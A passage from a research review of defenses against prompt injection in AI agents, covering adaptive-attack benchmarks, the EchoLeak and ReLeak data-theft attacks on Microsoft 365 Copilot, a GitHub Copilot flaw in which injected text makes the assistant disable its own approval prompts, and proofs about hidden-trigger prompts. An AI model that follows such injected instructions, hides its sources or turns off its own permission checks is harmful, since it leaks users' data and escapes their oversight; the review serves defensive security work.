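| Meta SecAlign | Trained model | 73% | 5% | 96% | 37 |

PIGuard resisted the attacks best, but it nearly halved the agent's utility. The trained models did no better than the detectors. StruQ, which Nasr and colleagues tested separately, failed in every case they tried. Testing with a fixed attack can reveal little about a model's weaknesses. The clearest example is GPT-5 Mini with no added defense. AgentDojo's standard attack never succeeded against it, but the adaptive attack succeeded in 75% of cases.

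Knowing the defense helped the attacker but was not always necessary. Against MELON with a Llama model as the agent, the search succeeded in 76% of cases without information about the defense and in 95% with full information.

### The human competition

Nasr and colleagues also held a competition with $20,000 in prizes, in which more than 500 participants beat all 40 challenges. Each challenge was based on an AgentDojo task. Participants could watch the agent's actions after every submission, but nobody told them whether a defense was present.

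In the 29 scenarios that both the humans and the automated search attempted, the humans succeeded in all of them and the search in 69%. This comparison favors the humans, because a scenario counted as a human success if any one participant succeeded. Of the three people who attempted all 29, the best succeeded in 75%, and the search did better than the other two.

Most individual submissions failed. With MELON in place, at most 2.4% of submissions succeeded against any of the six models. The competition tested each defense on only one combination of user task and attacker goal, so its results can't reliably rank the defenses. For four of the six models, a larger share of submissions succeeded with Spotlighting than without it, though differences in the participants' skill and effort could explain that.

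### Adaptive tests of sanitizers

DataFilter's developers tested it against two kinds of adaptive attack. The first were handwritten attacks on the filter model itself. None succeeded on AgentDojo, compared with 15.7% without DataFilter, and at most 1% succeeded in their other tests. The second kind came from the automated search in *The Attacker Moves Second*. Chawin Sitawarin, who co-wrote that paper, supplied the results. These attacks succeeded 83% of the time against DataFilter, 93% against PromptArmor and 100% against an undefended agent.

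Wang and colleagues acknowledge that DataFilter cannot withstand adaptive attacks. They call it unrealistic to assume that the attacker knows the defense, but useful as a worst case. The assumption seems quite realistic for DataFilter, because they have published the model, so attackers can test messages on it before sending them.

*PISanitizer* reports that its sanitizer withstood both hand-written adaptive attacks and an automated search of 500 steps. Runpeng Geng, who led that work, later helped to overturn the result. Geng, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *PIArena*, had a small language model rewrite each injection in ten different styles and then revise the failures according to how the defense had responded. The attacker could submit texts to the defense and see the output, but had no access to its internal workings. They tested eight defenses on 13 sets of tasks, such as answering questions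 and summarizing reports, with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model doing the tasks. These are the averages:

| Defense | Kind | Utility without attack | Fixed attack success | Adaptive attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 74% | 72% | 99% |
| PISanitizer | Sanitizer | 74% | 4% | 86% |
| DataFilter | Sanitizer | 63% | 22% | 58% |
| PromptArmor | Sanitizer | 74% | 58% | 92% |
| PromptGuard | Detector | 66% | 25% | 92% |
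| PIGuard | Detector | 72% | 22% | 79% |
| DataSentinel | Detector | 55% | 12% | 45% |
| Attention Tracker | Detector | 15% | 0% | 1% |
| SecAlign++ | Trained model | 58% | 7% | 21% |

A developer who chose a sanitizer by its results against the fixed attack would have picked PISanitizer, but PISanitizer did much worse than DataFilter once the attacker adapted. DataFilter did worse than its average on short texts, where the adaptive attack succeeded between 65% and 98% of the time. The attack succeeded less often on most of the long documents, perhaps because DataFilter deletes so much of them.

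Attention Tracker stopped nearly everything, including most legitimate work. Of the defenses that left the model reasonably useful, SecAlign++ did best, with an attack success rate of 21%. That low rate may partly reflect a weak attacker. Geng and colleagues used a 4-billion-parameter model, while in the earlier study Nasr and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro with up to 800 attempts and reached 96% against Meta SecAlign. The studies also used different tasks, so the two rates are not directly comparable.

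Even when attackers did not adapt, results did not carry over well from one benchmark to another. On WASP, a benchmark for web agents, 38% of attacks succeeded with PISanitizer and 37% without it, and DataFilter reduced utility from 62% to 6%.

Geng and colleagues then tried attacks that gave the model false information relevant to the user's question, so the text needed no instruction. These attacks succeeded 81% of the time with no defense, 67% with PISanitizer, 78% with DataFilter and 82% with PromptArmor.

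Bhagwatkar and colleagues tested their own filter on AgentDojo's team chat tasks in three stages: a standard attack, seven deceptive templates, and attacks revised up to ten times by a language model with knowledge of the defense. The filter stopped every standard attack, but the cumulative success rate rose to 12.5% after the second stage and 30% after the third. PromptArmor's rose from 8% to 72% and then 75.5%. The paper describes its own filter as strongly robust, which is hard to accept when nearly a third of attacks eventually succeeded. However, the chat tasks are the easiest part of AgentDojo to attack. In Das and colleagues' tests, attacks on an undefended GPT-4o succeeded 92% of the time on those tasks and 35% overall.

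### Expert attacks on CommandSans

Researchers at ETH Zurich and the security company Snyk asked experts to attack their sanitizer, CommandSans. The target was an e-mail agent that could read, search and send messages. Each attacker could place one e-mail in the inbox before the user asked for a summary of messages about a bank. The attacker won if the agent sent the summary to an outsider or sent a particular false message to someone else.

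The attackers had the agent's design and the source code, but not the trained filter model. They could turn the filter off to practice, and after each attempt they saw which words it had removed. Das and colleagues do not say how many experts took part. Of about 360 submissions, 2.8% succeeded, compared with 34.4% without the filter.

This is a more realistic test than a fixed benchmark, and the reduction is large. But the figure is a rate per submission, and an attacker needs only one success. If each attempt had the same independent chance *p* of working, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts would be:

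`1 − (1 − p)^n`

With *p* at 2.8%, the chance of at least one success in 50 independent attempts is about 76%. Real attempts are not independent, since people learn from failures and repeat bad ideas, but a low success rate per attempt doesn't mean that a persistent attacker will fail. Submissions against MELON in the human competition succeeded about as rarely, yet the automated search beat it in 71% to 95% of cases, depending on the model.

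Das and colleagues found two kinds of successful attack. They trained CommandSans* to resist one, and they acknowledge the other, which avoids giving the agent direct instructions, as a limitation of their approach. Attacks on CommandSans* succeeded 1.7% of the time, but this is weak evidence of how it would hold up against adaptive attackers, because they trained it after the challenge, whose submissions had targeted the earlier version.

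### Small budgets, small effects

In two other studies, adaptation made little difference. *SIEVE* (2025) presents a defense that checks an agent's proposed actions. A language model received the defense's scoring rules, its threshold and a record of how the defense had handled the original attack, and then rewrote the attack once. The attack success rate rose only from 5.9% to 7.5%. However, the model had no chance to revise the attack again if the rewrite failed.

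*Hidden-in-Plain-Text* (2026) tested a more traditional sanitizer, which removes hidden text and risky attributes from web pages before a model reads them. On 2,350 real pages, the attack success rate was 12.0% with the original attacks and 15.8% with adaptive ones. The sanitizer filters text by where it is hidden, regardless of its content, which may be why new wording helped attackers so little. It would presumably leave visible instructions in place.

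### What a convincing test would need

Several requirements follow from these studies:

- The attackers should know how the filter works and be able to run it. Withholding the details measures how well the developers keep a secret.
- The report should give the number of attempts and show how success grows with it, both per attempt and per target. A bare percentage can't distinguish a strong filter from an impatient attacker.
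- People from outside the project should attack the filter, as well as automated tools. Nasr and colleagues recommend giving human testers full details of the defense, and they ask developers to make their defenses easy for others to test.
- The test should measure utility with the same settings, on tasks that include legitimate instructions and long documents. The injected text must not overwrite information the agent needs.
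- Someone should check the successes. One automated attacker in *The Attacker Moves Second* learned to raise its score without really defeating the defense, so Nasr and colleagues verified the attacks by hand.
- After each repair, the attackers should start again.

Even then, a test can only fail to find an attack. It can't prove that none exists.

No sanitizer has yet passed a test that meets all these requirements. DataFilter, PISanitizer and PromptArmor have faced strong automated attackers and failed. Only its developers have attacked Bhagwatkar and colleagues' filter, with ten revisions per attack. Human experts have attacked CommandSans in a single e-mail scenario, but they did not attack CommandSans*, and neither Nasr and colleagues nor Geng and colleagues tested CommandSans. *PARSE* (2026), which presents a competing sanitizer for professional documents, reports no known test of CommandSans's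 method against injections written in the ordinary language of law or finance. Neither of the large comparisons included SONAR, Soft Instruction Control or Lim and colleagues' SPILLWAY.

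## Which other failures of web sanitizers have recurred with natural language?

Adaptive tests measure how often a sanitizer fails but are less useful for explaining why. On the web, researchers traced many failures to a few causes, and four of them suggest specific predictions about natural language. Much of the evidence comes from researchers' repeated attacks since 2024 on Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers employees' questions using their mail and their company's files.

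### Small filters in front of large models

Web sanitizers often let script through because they parsed markup differently from the browser. The equivalent in natural language would be a filter that passes a text as harmless when the main model interprets it as an instruction.

The filter is usually much simpler than the model it protects. *Bypassing LLM Guardrails* (2025) explains that many products look for injections with a fine-tuned BERT, a small language model that can classify text. Most of these filters only detect injections, but a sanitizer has to recognize the same passages before it can delete them.

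Small models also process less text at once. According to *Prompt Overflow* (2026), most current filters of this kind handle about 512 tokens at a time, while GPT-5.1 accepts 400,000. A document that long would have to be split into nearly 800 pieces for the filter. The filter judges each piece separately, but the main model can combine information from all of them. *Prompt Overflow* presents an attack that exploits this difference.

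Encoded text creates a similar gap. *AttackEval* (2026) compared several kinds of injection and found that obfuscation, which disguises the wording, consistently worked best. Models learn to decode text because legitimate tasks require it, for instance when another program returns its data in base64, but filters typically examine only the encoded characters. A filter could decode everything first, which is slow and error-prone, or treat all heavily encoded text as suspicious, which would block a lot of legitimate data. According to *AttackEval*, neither is a clean solution.

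There is less evidence on other languages. Microsoft (2025) trains its classifier, Prompt Shields, on known attacks in several languages, which suggests that it sees a possible gap there. It gives no figures for how well the classifier does in each language.

Invisible characters have played a part in a real vulnerability, but they deceived a person rather than a filter. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes a February 2024 flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, which Microsoft fixed that July. A hostile e-mail made Copilot search the user's inbox and add what it found to a link in invisible characters. Clicking the link sent the data out.

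### EchoLeak

The best-documented case of a filter and a model interpreting the same input differently in a commercial product is EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711). Researchers at Aim Security, an AI security vendor, developed the attack in January 2025 and reported it to Microsoft. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) gives their account.

When an employee asks a question, Copilot searches the employee's mail, files and chats, and adds the relevant passages to the model's input. Outsiders can't ask Copilot anything, but they can send the employee an e-mail. The researchers sent a long one that covered many ordinary office topics, so Copilot was likely to retrieve it for one question or another. The employee didn't have to open it. Four protections should have prevented any harm:

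1. A classifier checked incoming text for injections before it reached the model. The researchers wrote their instructions as if for the human recipient and never mentioned AI, and the classifier let the e-mail through.
2. Copilot removed links to outside websites from its answers, because the address in a link can carry stolen data. But Copilot's answers were in Markdown, a notation for formatting plain text, and Markdown has several ways to write a link. The filter missed some of them.
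3. A Content Security Policy limited the hosts from which the page could load images. Browsers load images without waiting for a click, so an image is a more dangerous way out than a link. One of the permitted hosts, a Microsoft Teams service, would fetch any outside address it was given, and it passed the data on.
4. Copilot normally names the documents it has used. The e-mail asked its recipient never to refer to it, and Copilot left it out.

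Together, these failures let the e-mail send the most sensitive information in Copilot's context to the researchers' server, and the user would have noticed at most a broken image.

The classifier's mistake differs from a parsing differential on the web, where the HTML standard determines which parser is right. The e-mail addressed its recipient, so the classifier may have interpreted the wording correctly, but the model still acted on the e-mail. A sanitizer such as CommandSans, which deletes only instructions addressed to an AI, might have kept the same sentences. Ravia says such e-mails are inherently difficult, though not impossible, to detect, and that developers lack good collections of real injections for training classifiers.

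The link filter failed in a more familiar way, because it recognized only some of the link formats that the program receiving its output accepted. Chrome's built-in sanitizer later had a similar flaw in its handling of animated drawings. The image policy relied on a list of permitted hosts and, as usual with such lists, its safety depended on everything those hosts could do.

Ravia's team also found a mismatch between embedding models and large language models, though their attack did not rely on it. Assistants like Copilot often find relevant passages with an embedding model, which turns each text into a list of numbers and compares the lists. In one such model from OpenAI, small random changes to a text's characters could lower its similarity to the original to 0.7, where 1 is a perfect match. A phrase about greeting cards and one about the philosophy of science scored higher than that.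 The researchers expected a large language model to interpret the original and altered texts equally well.

### How Microsoft fixed it

Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, date the first repairs to April 2025 and the full fix to May. Microsoft made the changes on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. The flaw became public on 11 June. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first "real-world" exploit of its kind, meaning that it worked on a live product. Microsoft said that nobody had exploited the flaw, according to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*.

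Copilot now removes from outside content any embedded images and the kind of link the filter had missed, according to Reddy and Gujral. Microsoft also reportedly added options to keep outside messages out of Copilot's input in some contexts. The first change extends a denylist. The second is more reliable because the hostile text never reaches the model, but Copilot may then miss information the employee needs.

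Reddy and Gujral think that strictly separating outside text could have blocked the attack, and suggest putting tags around that text and telling the model to obey nothing inside them. That seems optimistic, because in Microsoft's own experiments with spotlighting, markers before and after a document only halved the success rate of simple attacks.

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that Microsoft rated EchoLeak's severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US government's vulnerability database rated it 7.5. GCVE, another public database, puts EchoLeak in the general class of injection flaws, whose full name refers to a failure to neutralize "special elements". That phrase describes the overlooked links well, but the instructions that started the attack were ordinary English.

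### New ways out of Copilot

In July 2025 Microsoft explained that it did not rely on blocking every injection. It distinguishes probabilistic defenses such as classifiers, which make an attack less likely to succeed, from deterministic defenses, which can guarantee that a particular attack fails. Microsoft uses fixed rules to block known methods of getting data out, and says that when someone reports such a method, it also looks for variants.

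A list of known ways for data to leave is another denylist, and researchers soon found gaps in it. Varonis, a data security company, demonstrated two attacks that each needed a single click. The first, Reprompt, affected the consumer version of Copilot, and The Next Web reports that Microsoft patched it in January 2026. Taler (2026) explains in *SearchLeak* that the second worked on the business version and could steal e-mails, meeting details, files and login codes. Microsoft rated it critical, although its numerical score was only 6.5.

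On 3 December 2026 the EchoLeak team, which now belongs to Cato Networks, published three more attacks that needed no click. Simonovich (2026), in *ReLeak*, presents them as a sequel. As in EchoLeak, each began with an e-mail that Copilot retrieved while answering an ordinary question. Faisal (2026), in *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief*, describes how the data got out:

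- In the first attack, Copilot put the data into the address of an image, and Microsoft's Bing service fetched that address. Microsoft fixed this on 15 November.
- In the second, Copilot saved a document containing a link that carried the data. Microsoft's background processing later accessed the file and sent the data out. The fix came on 11 November.
- In the third, the researchers got around the network restrictions on the sandbox where Copilot runs program code, and sent the data out directly. Microsoft fixed this on 17 September.

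The image route was not entirely new, because SearchLeak had used a similar one through Bing, according to *Письмо даже не нужно открывать* (Antipov, 2026), a report for a Russian security news site. The sandbox's failure is more surprising, because Microsoft's documentation guaranteed that the sandbox had no network traffic in either direction, and it shows that even a deterministic defense depends on correct implementation.

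Microsoft's injection defenses blocked none of the three attacks. Cato concluded that "too little progress has been made", though it sells competing security products and has an interest in saying so. Its evidence supports that conclusion for detecting injections, but not for blocking the routes by which data could leave, since Microsoft was able to close each one. Cato knew of no affected customers.

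OpenAI had a similar problem in 2025 with ShadowLeak, which *Compositional Threat Analysis* also describes. ChatGPT's Deep Research tool, when connected to a user's Gmail account, could follow visually hidden instructions in an e-mail and send inbox data to an attacker's web address. The request came from OpenAI's servers, so a policy in the user's browser could not have stopped it, and a company monitoring its own computers might have seen nothing. OpenAI fixed the flaw that August, and there was no evidence of a public campaign against victims.

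### Sanitizers that obey the text

Hostile markup rarely takes control of a web sanitizer, though DOM clobbering is one of the exceptions. Such takeovers could become common with natural language, because a sanitizer that is a language model may follow the instructions it should remove.

In laboratory tests, a paraphrasing model tested by Datta and colleagues and a GPT-4 filter tested by Das and colleagues both obeyed instructions in the text they were supposed to clean.

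Training can reduce the problem, since handwritten attacks aimed at DataFilter's model almost never worked. An automated search did beat DataFilter, but that result is harder to interpret. A filter can fail by following an instruction or by not detecting it, and counting successful attacks doesn't distinguish the two.

CommandSans can mislabel an instruction but cannot obey one. An attacker who takes over a sanitizer that generates text can corrupt its output, but can use it for actions such as sending an e-mail only if the model has tools.

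The accounts of EchoLeak and ReLeak describe filters that missed the hostile e-mails, not filters that followed instructions in them. These accounts therefore add nothing to the laboratory evidence for this prediction.

### Harm that comes later

Markup that passes a web sanitizer can become script when a browser parses it again or a site puts it in a different place. Text in an AI agent can also move into a saved file, a memory that lasts across conversations, or another agent's input, where an earlier check may no longer hold.

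The second ReLeak attack is a close match. The document that Copilot saved did nothing during the conversation. According to Antipov, Microsoft's servers sent out the data one to eight minutes after the conversation ended, even if nobody opened the file. A filter that examined only Copilot's on-screen answers would have missed the leak.

An attack can also persist by changing settings. *Prompt Injection Attacks on Agentic Coding Assistants* (Maloyan and Namiot, 2026) describes CVE-2025-53773, a flaw in GitHub Copilot, a separate product that helps programmers write code. Hostile text in a bug report or code comment could lead the assistant to change its own settings file so that it stopped asking the user before using its tools. The change looked like an ordinary edit to a project file, but any later injection could then run commands without the user's approval. In August 2025 Microsoft made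 this setting require an explicit action by the user.

CoSnitch, a chain of flaws that Varonis found in Copilot, is an example involving memory. TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot* (August 2026) reports that it got around Copilot's guardrails by combining malicious links with persistent memory poisoning, which plants text in what the assistant remembers. Microsoft has patched the flaws. Memory poisoning fully matches the web failure only when a filter has approved the text before the assistant stores it. Otherwise, the hostile text arrived through a route that nobody was checking.

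*The prompt injection that survived your sanitizer*, a blog post on tianpan.co, argues that a filter on the user's messages does not check web pages, database results or the output of other agents. A supervising agent may trust a worker's report even though the worker has just read a stranger's document. The reasoning is sound, and Maloyan and Namiot also list spread from agent to agent as a type of attack. But the post offers no experiment on what happens when a sanitizer approves a document and an agent then summarizes it for another. That would be the real counterpart of parsing and serializing markup a second time, so for now it is better to treat the prediction as untested.

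On the web, deleting a forbidden tag could also join the text on either side into a new forbidden tag. *Prompt Overflow* provides partial evidence of a similar failure with natural language, in which a filter approves every piece of a long text but the model responds to the whole. A separate question is whether a sanitizer's own deletions can turn harmless fragments of prose into an instruction. CommandSans, PISanitizer and SONAR all delete passages and keep the surrounding text, but their published results do not measure this effect separately. PISanitizer and Soft Instruction Control check the text again after editing it, which should reduce the risk.

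### Edits and reactions that help the attacker

Attackers could make browsers' XSS filters disable a page's own security code. This suggests that attackers could also get a prompt sanitizer to delete a sentence that protects the user, such as a warning that a payment request is fraudulent.

Sanitizers do delete useful text by accident, including payment instructions that the user wanted the agent to follow. The main tests did not examine whether an attacker can choose what a sanitizer deletes, so this prediction is untested. In EchoLeak, the user did lose a useful clue, the name of the e-mail behind Copilot's answer, but no filter removed it. The model left it out because it followed an instruction in the e-mail.

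Weak evidence suggests that a sanitizer's edits can make an attack more likely to succeed. In AgentDojo's travel tasks, attacks on GPT-4o succeeded about twice as often with the first version of CommandSans as without it. Similarly, some web pages were safe until a filter edited them. However, the CommandSans result comes from one group of tasks in one benchmark, and attacks succeeded no more often with the second version than with no sanitizer.

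Attackers can also learn from how a filter responds. The ReLeak researchers used AI agents to look for weaknesses in Copilot. According to Antipov, the agents worked under human guidance to write test cases, analyze Copilot's refusals and adjust the next tests. A refusal helps the attacker whether it comes from a filter or from the model itself. In laboratory tests, automated attackers have similarly used detectors' confidence scores to improve their attempts.

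Someone who sends a hostile e-mail to a stranger usually gets no such feedback, because the recipient's filter can remove the text and alert the company's security staff without replying to the sender. But an attacker who subscribes to the same product can practice on it first, just as attackers could test their scripts against a browser's filter.

The XSS filters had a more serious leak, because their reactions could reveal the contents of a victim's page. Microsoft warns of a related leak in AI agents, in which an outsider learns one bit of private information by observing whether the agent uses a certain tool. That signal comes from the agent's action, not from a filter. Whether a prompt filter's blocking decisions can expose private data in the same way is also untested.

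| Failure on the web | Prediction for natural language | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| The sanitizer and the browser interpret markup differently. | A filter passes text that the main model follows as an instruction. | Confirmed by EchoLeak and by research on long and encoded texts. Evidence on other languages is thin. |
| Hostile markup interferes with the sanitizer. | A sanitizer that is a language model obeys the text it should clean. | Confirmed in laboratory tests. EchoLeak and ReLeak were not cases of it. |
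| Clean markup becomes script in a new place. | Text or settings saved earlier cause harm later. | Confirmed for saved files and settings. CoSnitch used poisoned memory, but a match requires that a filter approved the text first. |
| A second parse changes what the sanitizer checked. | A summary passed between agents makes approved text harmful. | Plausible but untested. |
| Deleting a tag joins fragments into a new one. | Separate harmless passages act together as an instruction. | Partial support from filters that judge long texts in pieces. The effect of deletions is untested. |
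| The filter disables a page's own protection. | An attacker gets a sanitizer to delete a warning. | Untested. One benchmark result suggests that edits can sometimes help an attack. |
| The filter's reaction reveals private data. | An attacker learns something from what the filter blocks. | Refusals and detector scores have helped attackers improve their attempts. Leaks of private data this way are untested. |

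## Can any rewriting of untrusted text be proved safe?

Testing can't establish that a sanitizer is safe. A proof could, but several theorems limit what anyone can prove about a filter that lets ordinary prose through. But proofs are possible if conventional software restricts the sanitizer's output to a short list of values, or restricts what an agent can do after reading the text.

### Proving that two parsers agree

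Many web sanitizers failed because they parsed markup differently from the browser. *The Halting Problems of Network Stack Insecurity*, by Sassaman, Patterson and colleagues, explains in general terms why such differences are hard to rule out. Their approach, language-theoretic security, treats the inputs a program accepts as a formal language and the program's parser as a machine that decides which strings belong to that language. When two programs exchange messages, security depends on both parsers interpreting each message the same way.

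How hard this is to check depends on the language. Regular languages, such as dates in a fixed format, are the simplest, because a parser needs only a fixed amount of memory. Deterministic context-free languages also allow nesting, such as brackets within brackets, but the parser has only one possible move at each step. For both classes, an algorithm can determine whether any two grammars describe the same language. For more complex classes the question is undecidable, which means no algorithm can answer it correctly for every pair.

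The standard proof that no algorithm can always tell whether two context-free grammars produce the same strings relies on the halting problem. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no algorithm can determine, for every program, whether it will ever stop. For any program, we can construct a context-free grammar that produces every string except a correct step-by-step record of a run that ends. This grammar produces every string exactly when the program never stops. An algorithm that could compare any two grammars could therefore solve the halting problem by comparing this one with a grammar that produces all strings.

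Sassaman and colleagues illustrate the danger with the certificates that websites use to prove their identity. When a certificate contained several names, the OpenSSL library read only the first, while Internet Explorer and Firefox also accepted the others. An attacker could therefore get a certificate approved under one name and use it to impersonate another site. Sassaman and colleagues advise designers to keep input languages as simple as possible. For example, an application that accepts database commands should define a small, safe subset of SQL and generate a parser for only that subset.

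The theorem does not rule out proving that two particular parsers agree. A sanitizer that uses the browser's own tree, as `setHTML` does, has no second parser to compare. The theorem also doesn't quite fit HTML, because an HTML parser accepts every string, so two parsers have to be compared by the trees they build. Whether they always build the same tree is also undecidable for parsers written in a general-purpose programming language. With natural language, the problem arises before any question of decidability, because there is no grammar of instructions to compare the language model with.

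### Judging a text by what it would do

A filter could ignore grammar and try to determine what would happen if a model followed the text. In *LLM Censorship* (2023), Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues argue that no algorithm can always determine this. Their paper is about users who try to get forbidden content, such as malware, out of a model, so its results apply to prompt injection only by analogy.

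Their first argument uses Rice's theorem, by which no algorithm can determine, for every program, whether the program's behavior has a given property, unless all programs have it or none do. Suppose a filter could always tell whether a program ever deletes a file. Take a program that deletes nothing but may or may not stop, and add a final command that deletes a file. The new program deletes the file exactly when the old one stops, so the filter would solve the halting problem. Language models can receive programs as text and follow step-by-step instructions, so a filter that judges text by its effects has to judge programs as well.

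Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem assumes unlimited memory, so it does not strictly apply to real computers or to prompts of limited length. They cite virus detection as evidence that the practical problem is still hard. Undecidability rules out only a filter that is always right. A filter can still be safe if it rejects everything it cannot verify, though it will then reject many harmless texts.

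A further result in the same paper holds even for texts of limited length. It makes two assumptions:

- The model can apply any reversible transformation that the user describes, such as encryption, to its answer.
- A disguised version of a forbidden text counts as forbidden if the recipient can undo the disguise.

If a model can disguise its answers, any innocent-looking answer might be a forbidden one, and a filter that doesn't know which disguises the user can undo has to permit everything or nothing. This result covers only filters on a model's output. Glukhov and colleagues say they have no such proof for filters on its input, where prompt sanitizers work.

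### Prompts that no fast filter can recognize

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that for some language models, an attacker can efficiently write harmful prompts that no sufficiently fast input filter can distinguish from harmless ones. The proof is about harmful prompts in general, not prompt injection specifically.

The proof assumes that harmless prompts vary a great deal and that the filter runs much faster than the model. Ball and colleagues consider the difference in speed realistic, since anyone with a trustworthy filter as powerful as the model could use the filter's model instead. The proof also assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. These are puzzles that are quick to make but slow to solve, even with many computers working in parallel. In the version they use, the solver receives a starting number *r* and a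 number *n*, the product of two secret primes *p* and *q*, and has to calculate:

`r^(2^t) mod n`

The solver starts with *r* and squares it *t* times, keeping only the remainder after dividing by *n* each time. Each squaring needs the previous result, so extra computers don't help. The puzzle's maker knows the primes and can first replace the exponent 2<sup>*t*</sup> with its remainder after division by (*p* − 1)(*q* − 1). With *p* = 3, *q* = 11, *r* = 2 and *t* = 5, the solver gets 4, 16, 25, 31 and 4. The maker reduces the exponent from 32 to 12 and finds that 2<sup>12</sup> = 4,096 leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 33. When *t* is in the billions, this shortcut saves nearly all the work.

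The proof then has four steps:

1. The attacker encrypts a harmful instruction, with the puzzle's solution as the key. The puzzle and the encrypted instruction together look like random bits.
2. A program that writes ordinary prompts makes random choices between words. The attacker supplies these bits in place of the random numbers, and the result looks like any other prompt.
3. The model works backward from the words to the bits, solves the puzzle, decrypts the instruction and follows it.
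4. The filter doesn't have time to solve the puzzle, so it can't distinguish this prompt from a harmless one.

Ball and colleagues built the model in step 3 for the proof and admit that its behavior is contrived. Ordinary language models do not search their prompts for hidden puzzles. The theorem therefore leaves open whether a fast filter could protect a particular model that people use. Ball and colleagues reply that contrived weaknesses sometimes become real. In 2016 an attacker stole over $60 million from smart contracts on Ethereum, a cryptocurrency network, through a flaw once considered theoretical. This is a good reason for caution, but their conclusion that filters outside the model cannot achieve safety goes further than the theorem.

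They also consider filters that rewrite prompts, as sanitizers do. Here the attacker and the model share a secret key. The attacker uses it to hide a watermark, a pattern in the choice of words, in an ordinary-looking prompt. The model does something harmful whenever it detects the watermark. The rewriting fails if the watermark survives every edit the filter may make.

The result therefore depends on which edits the filter may make. Ball and colleagues note that fully provable watermarking is not yet possible, and that a filter allowed to discard the meaning could delete the text along with its watermark. A filter that replaces a whole e-mail with one word from a short list discards almost as much, and it would also remove any watermark.

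### Sorting e-mail into eight categories

Suppose a company wants to sort its e-mail into invoices, orders, complaints, job applications, meeting requests, newsletters, personal messages and everything else. A language model without tools reads one e-mail at a time and names a category. Ordinary software compares the answer with the eight permitted names and passes on the one that matches, or "everything else" if none does.

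A hostile e-mail may take over the model completely, but the software still passes on one of eight fixed values. A choice among *k* values carries at most log<sub>2</sub> *k* bits of information, so the e-mail controls at most:

`log2(8) = 3 bits`

It can't add a sentence, an address or a ninth category. Nobody has to decide whether the e-mail contains an instruction or predict what the model will do. The developer can examine all eight outcomes in advance. If each would be acceptable for any e-mail, the system is safe even for e-mails nobody has thought of yet.

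An attacker can still get an e-mail put in the wrong category. If a fraudster's e-mail is filed under invoices and the company automatically pays whatever arrives there, three bits of output are enough to cost it money. The proof is therefore only as good as the developer's judgment of what happens after the sorting. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) discusses a similar agent that searches files for invoices, using a separate model call for each file and allowing only a yes or no answer. At worst, a malicious file is marked as an invoice, which the attacker could also have achieved by replacing it with a real invoice. The calls need to be separate because otherwise one file could change the answers for all the others.

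The three-bit limit applies to each answer, so an attacker who sends 100 e-mails controls up to 300 bits. Glukhov and colleagues point out that a user who can query a model repeatedly could extract a forbidden text one bit at a time, even if the filter allows only two answers. In the mail example, the extra bits would matter if a later program assembled the categories into text, or if outsiders could see the categories and the model had access to secrets.

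### Agents that pass on only numbers and fixed choices

In *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (2025), Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues built three agents that work this way. In each, a quarantined model reads the untrusted text and can pass only whole numbers, decimal numbers, true-or-false values and choices from fixed lists to the model that acts.

- The shopping agent needs to know what customers think of a product. For each review, the quarantined model returns two scores from 0 to 10, one for how strongly the review supports the product and one for how relevant it is. That makes 121 combinations, or just under 7 bits. The agent receives the median scores and the number of reviews.
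- The calendar agent arranges meetings by e-mail. The quarantined model turns the other person's messages into a list of time slots.
- The bug-fixing agent repairs software. The quarantined model reads the bug report and returns the type of bug, the likely size of the repair, and the numbers of suspicious files and lines. Another model uses this to write three repair plans, and a judge that has read the report returns only the number of the best one.

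| Agent | Attack success rate, ordinary agent | Attack success rate, restricted agent | Utility, ordinary agent | Utility, restricted agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping (GPT-4o) | 31.7% | 0% | 21.8% | 22.4% |
| Calendar (GPT-4o) | 63.0% | 0% | 90.0% | 91.0% |
| Bug fixing (GPT-5.2) | 98.9% | 0% | 68.3% | 45.0% |

Jacob and colleagues tested each agent with one fixed attack text, which would be poor evidence that an ordinary filter is safe. But the zero attack success rates follow from their design, and the tests only confirm them. The restrictions did not reduce success in the shopping and calendar tasks, where a few numbers contain nearly everything the agent needs. The bug-fixing agent lost about a third of its successes, because bug reports explain a lot in words that line numbers can't replace.

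The guarantee covers only text that goes through the quarantined model. The shopping agent still reads the rest of the product page directly, so it trusts the seller's description, which might be untrustworthy on a real marketplace. Jacob and colleagues keep lists short so that nobody can encode a message in them, and even a single number needs a length limit for the same reason. They acknowledge that false information remains a problem. For example, a dishonest reviewer can still get a bad product a high score, and a misleading bug report can send the agent to the wrong file.

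### Adding a free-text field

Now suppose the company also wants a short summary of each e-mail, up to 200 characters long. With about 100 different characters to choose from, there are 100<sup>200</sup> possible summaries of full length. Together with the category, the e-mail now controls:

`log2(8 × 100^200) ≈ 1,330 bits`

Nobody can review that many outcomes, and 200 characters are enough to contain an instruction. If another language model with access to tools reads the summary, the proof no longer applies, and the developer again has to test whether that model follows instructions in its data.

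Instructions in the summary matter much less if only a person or a simple program reads it. The person may believe something false, but no model will carry them out. Glukhov and colleagues suggest a compromise in which the model chooses from a list of approved sentences with gaps, such as "[person] requests a meeting on [date]." The software stores the contents of the gaps separately, so another model can work with the sentence without reading what the stranger wrote.

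### The dual-model pattern

In April 2023 Simon Willison proposed a design for a whole agent based on the same separation. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe its three parts. A privileged model receives the user's request, plans the work and can use tools, but never reads untrusted text. A quarantined model reads the untrusted text but has no tools. The orchestrator is ordinary software that passes values between the two models.

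Suppose a user asks the agent to find an address in a document and send a report there. The privileged model has the quarantined model find the address. The orchestrator stores the answer under a name such as `$VAR1` and gives the privileged model only that name. The privileged model outputs a command to e-mail the report to `$VAR1`, and the orchestrator fills in the real address just before sending. If the document contains an instruction to delete the user's files, the privileged model never receives it.

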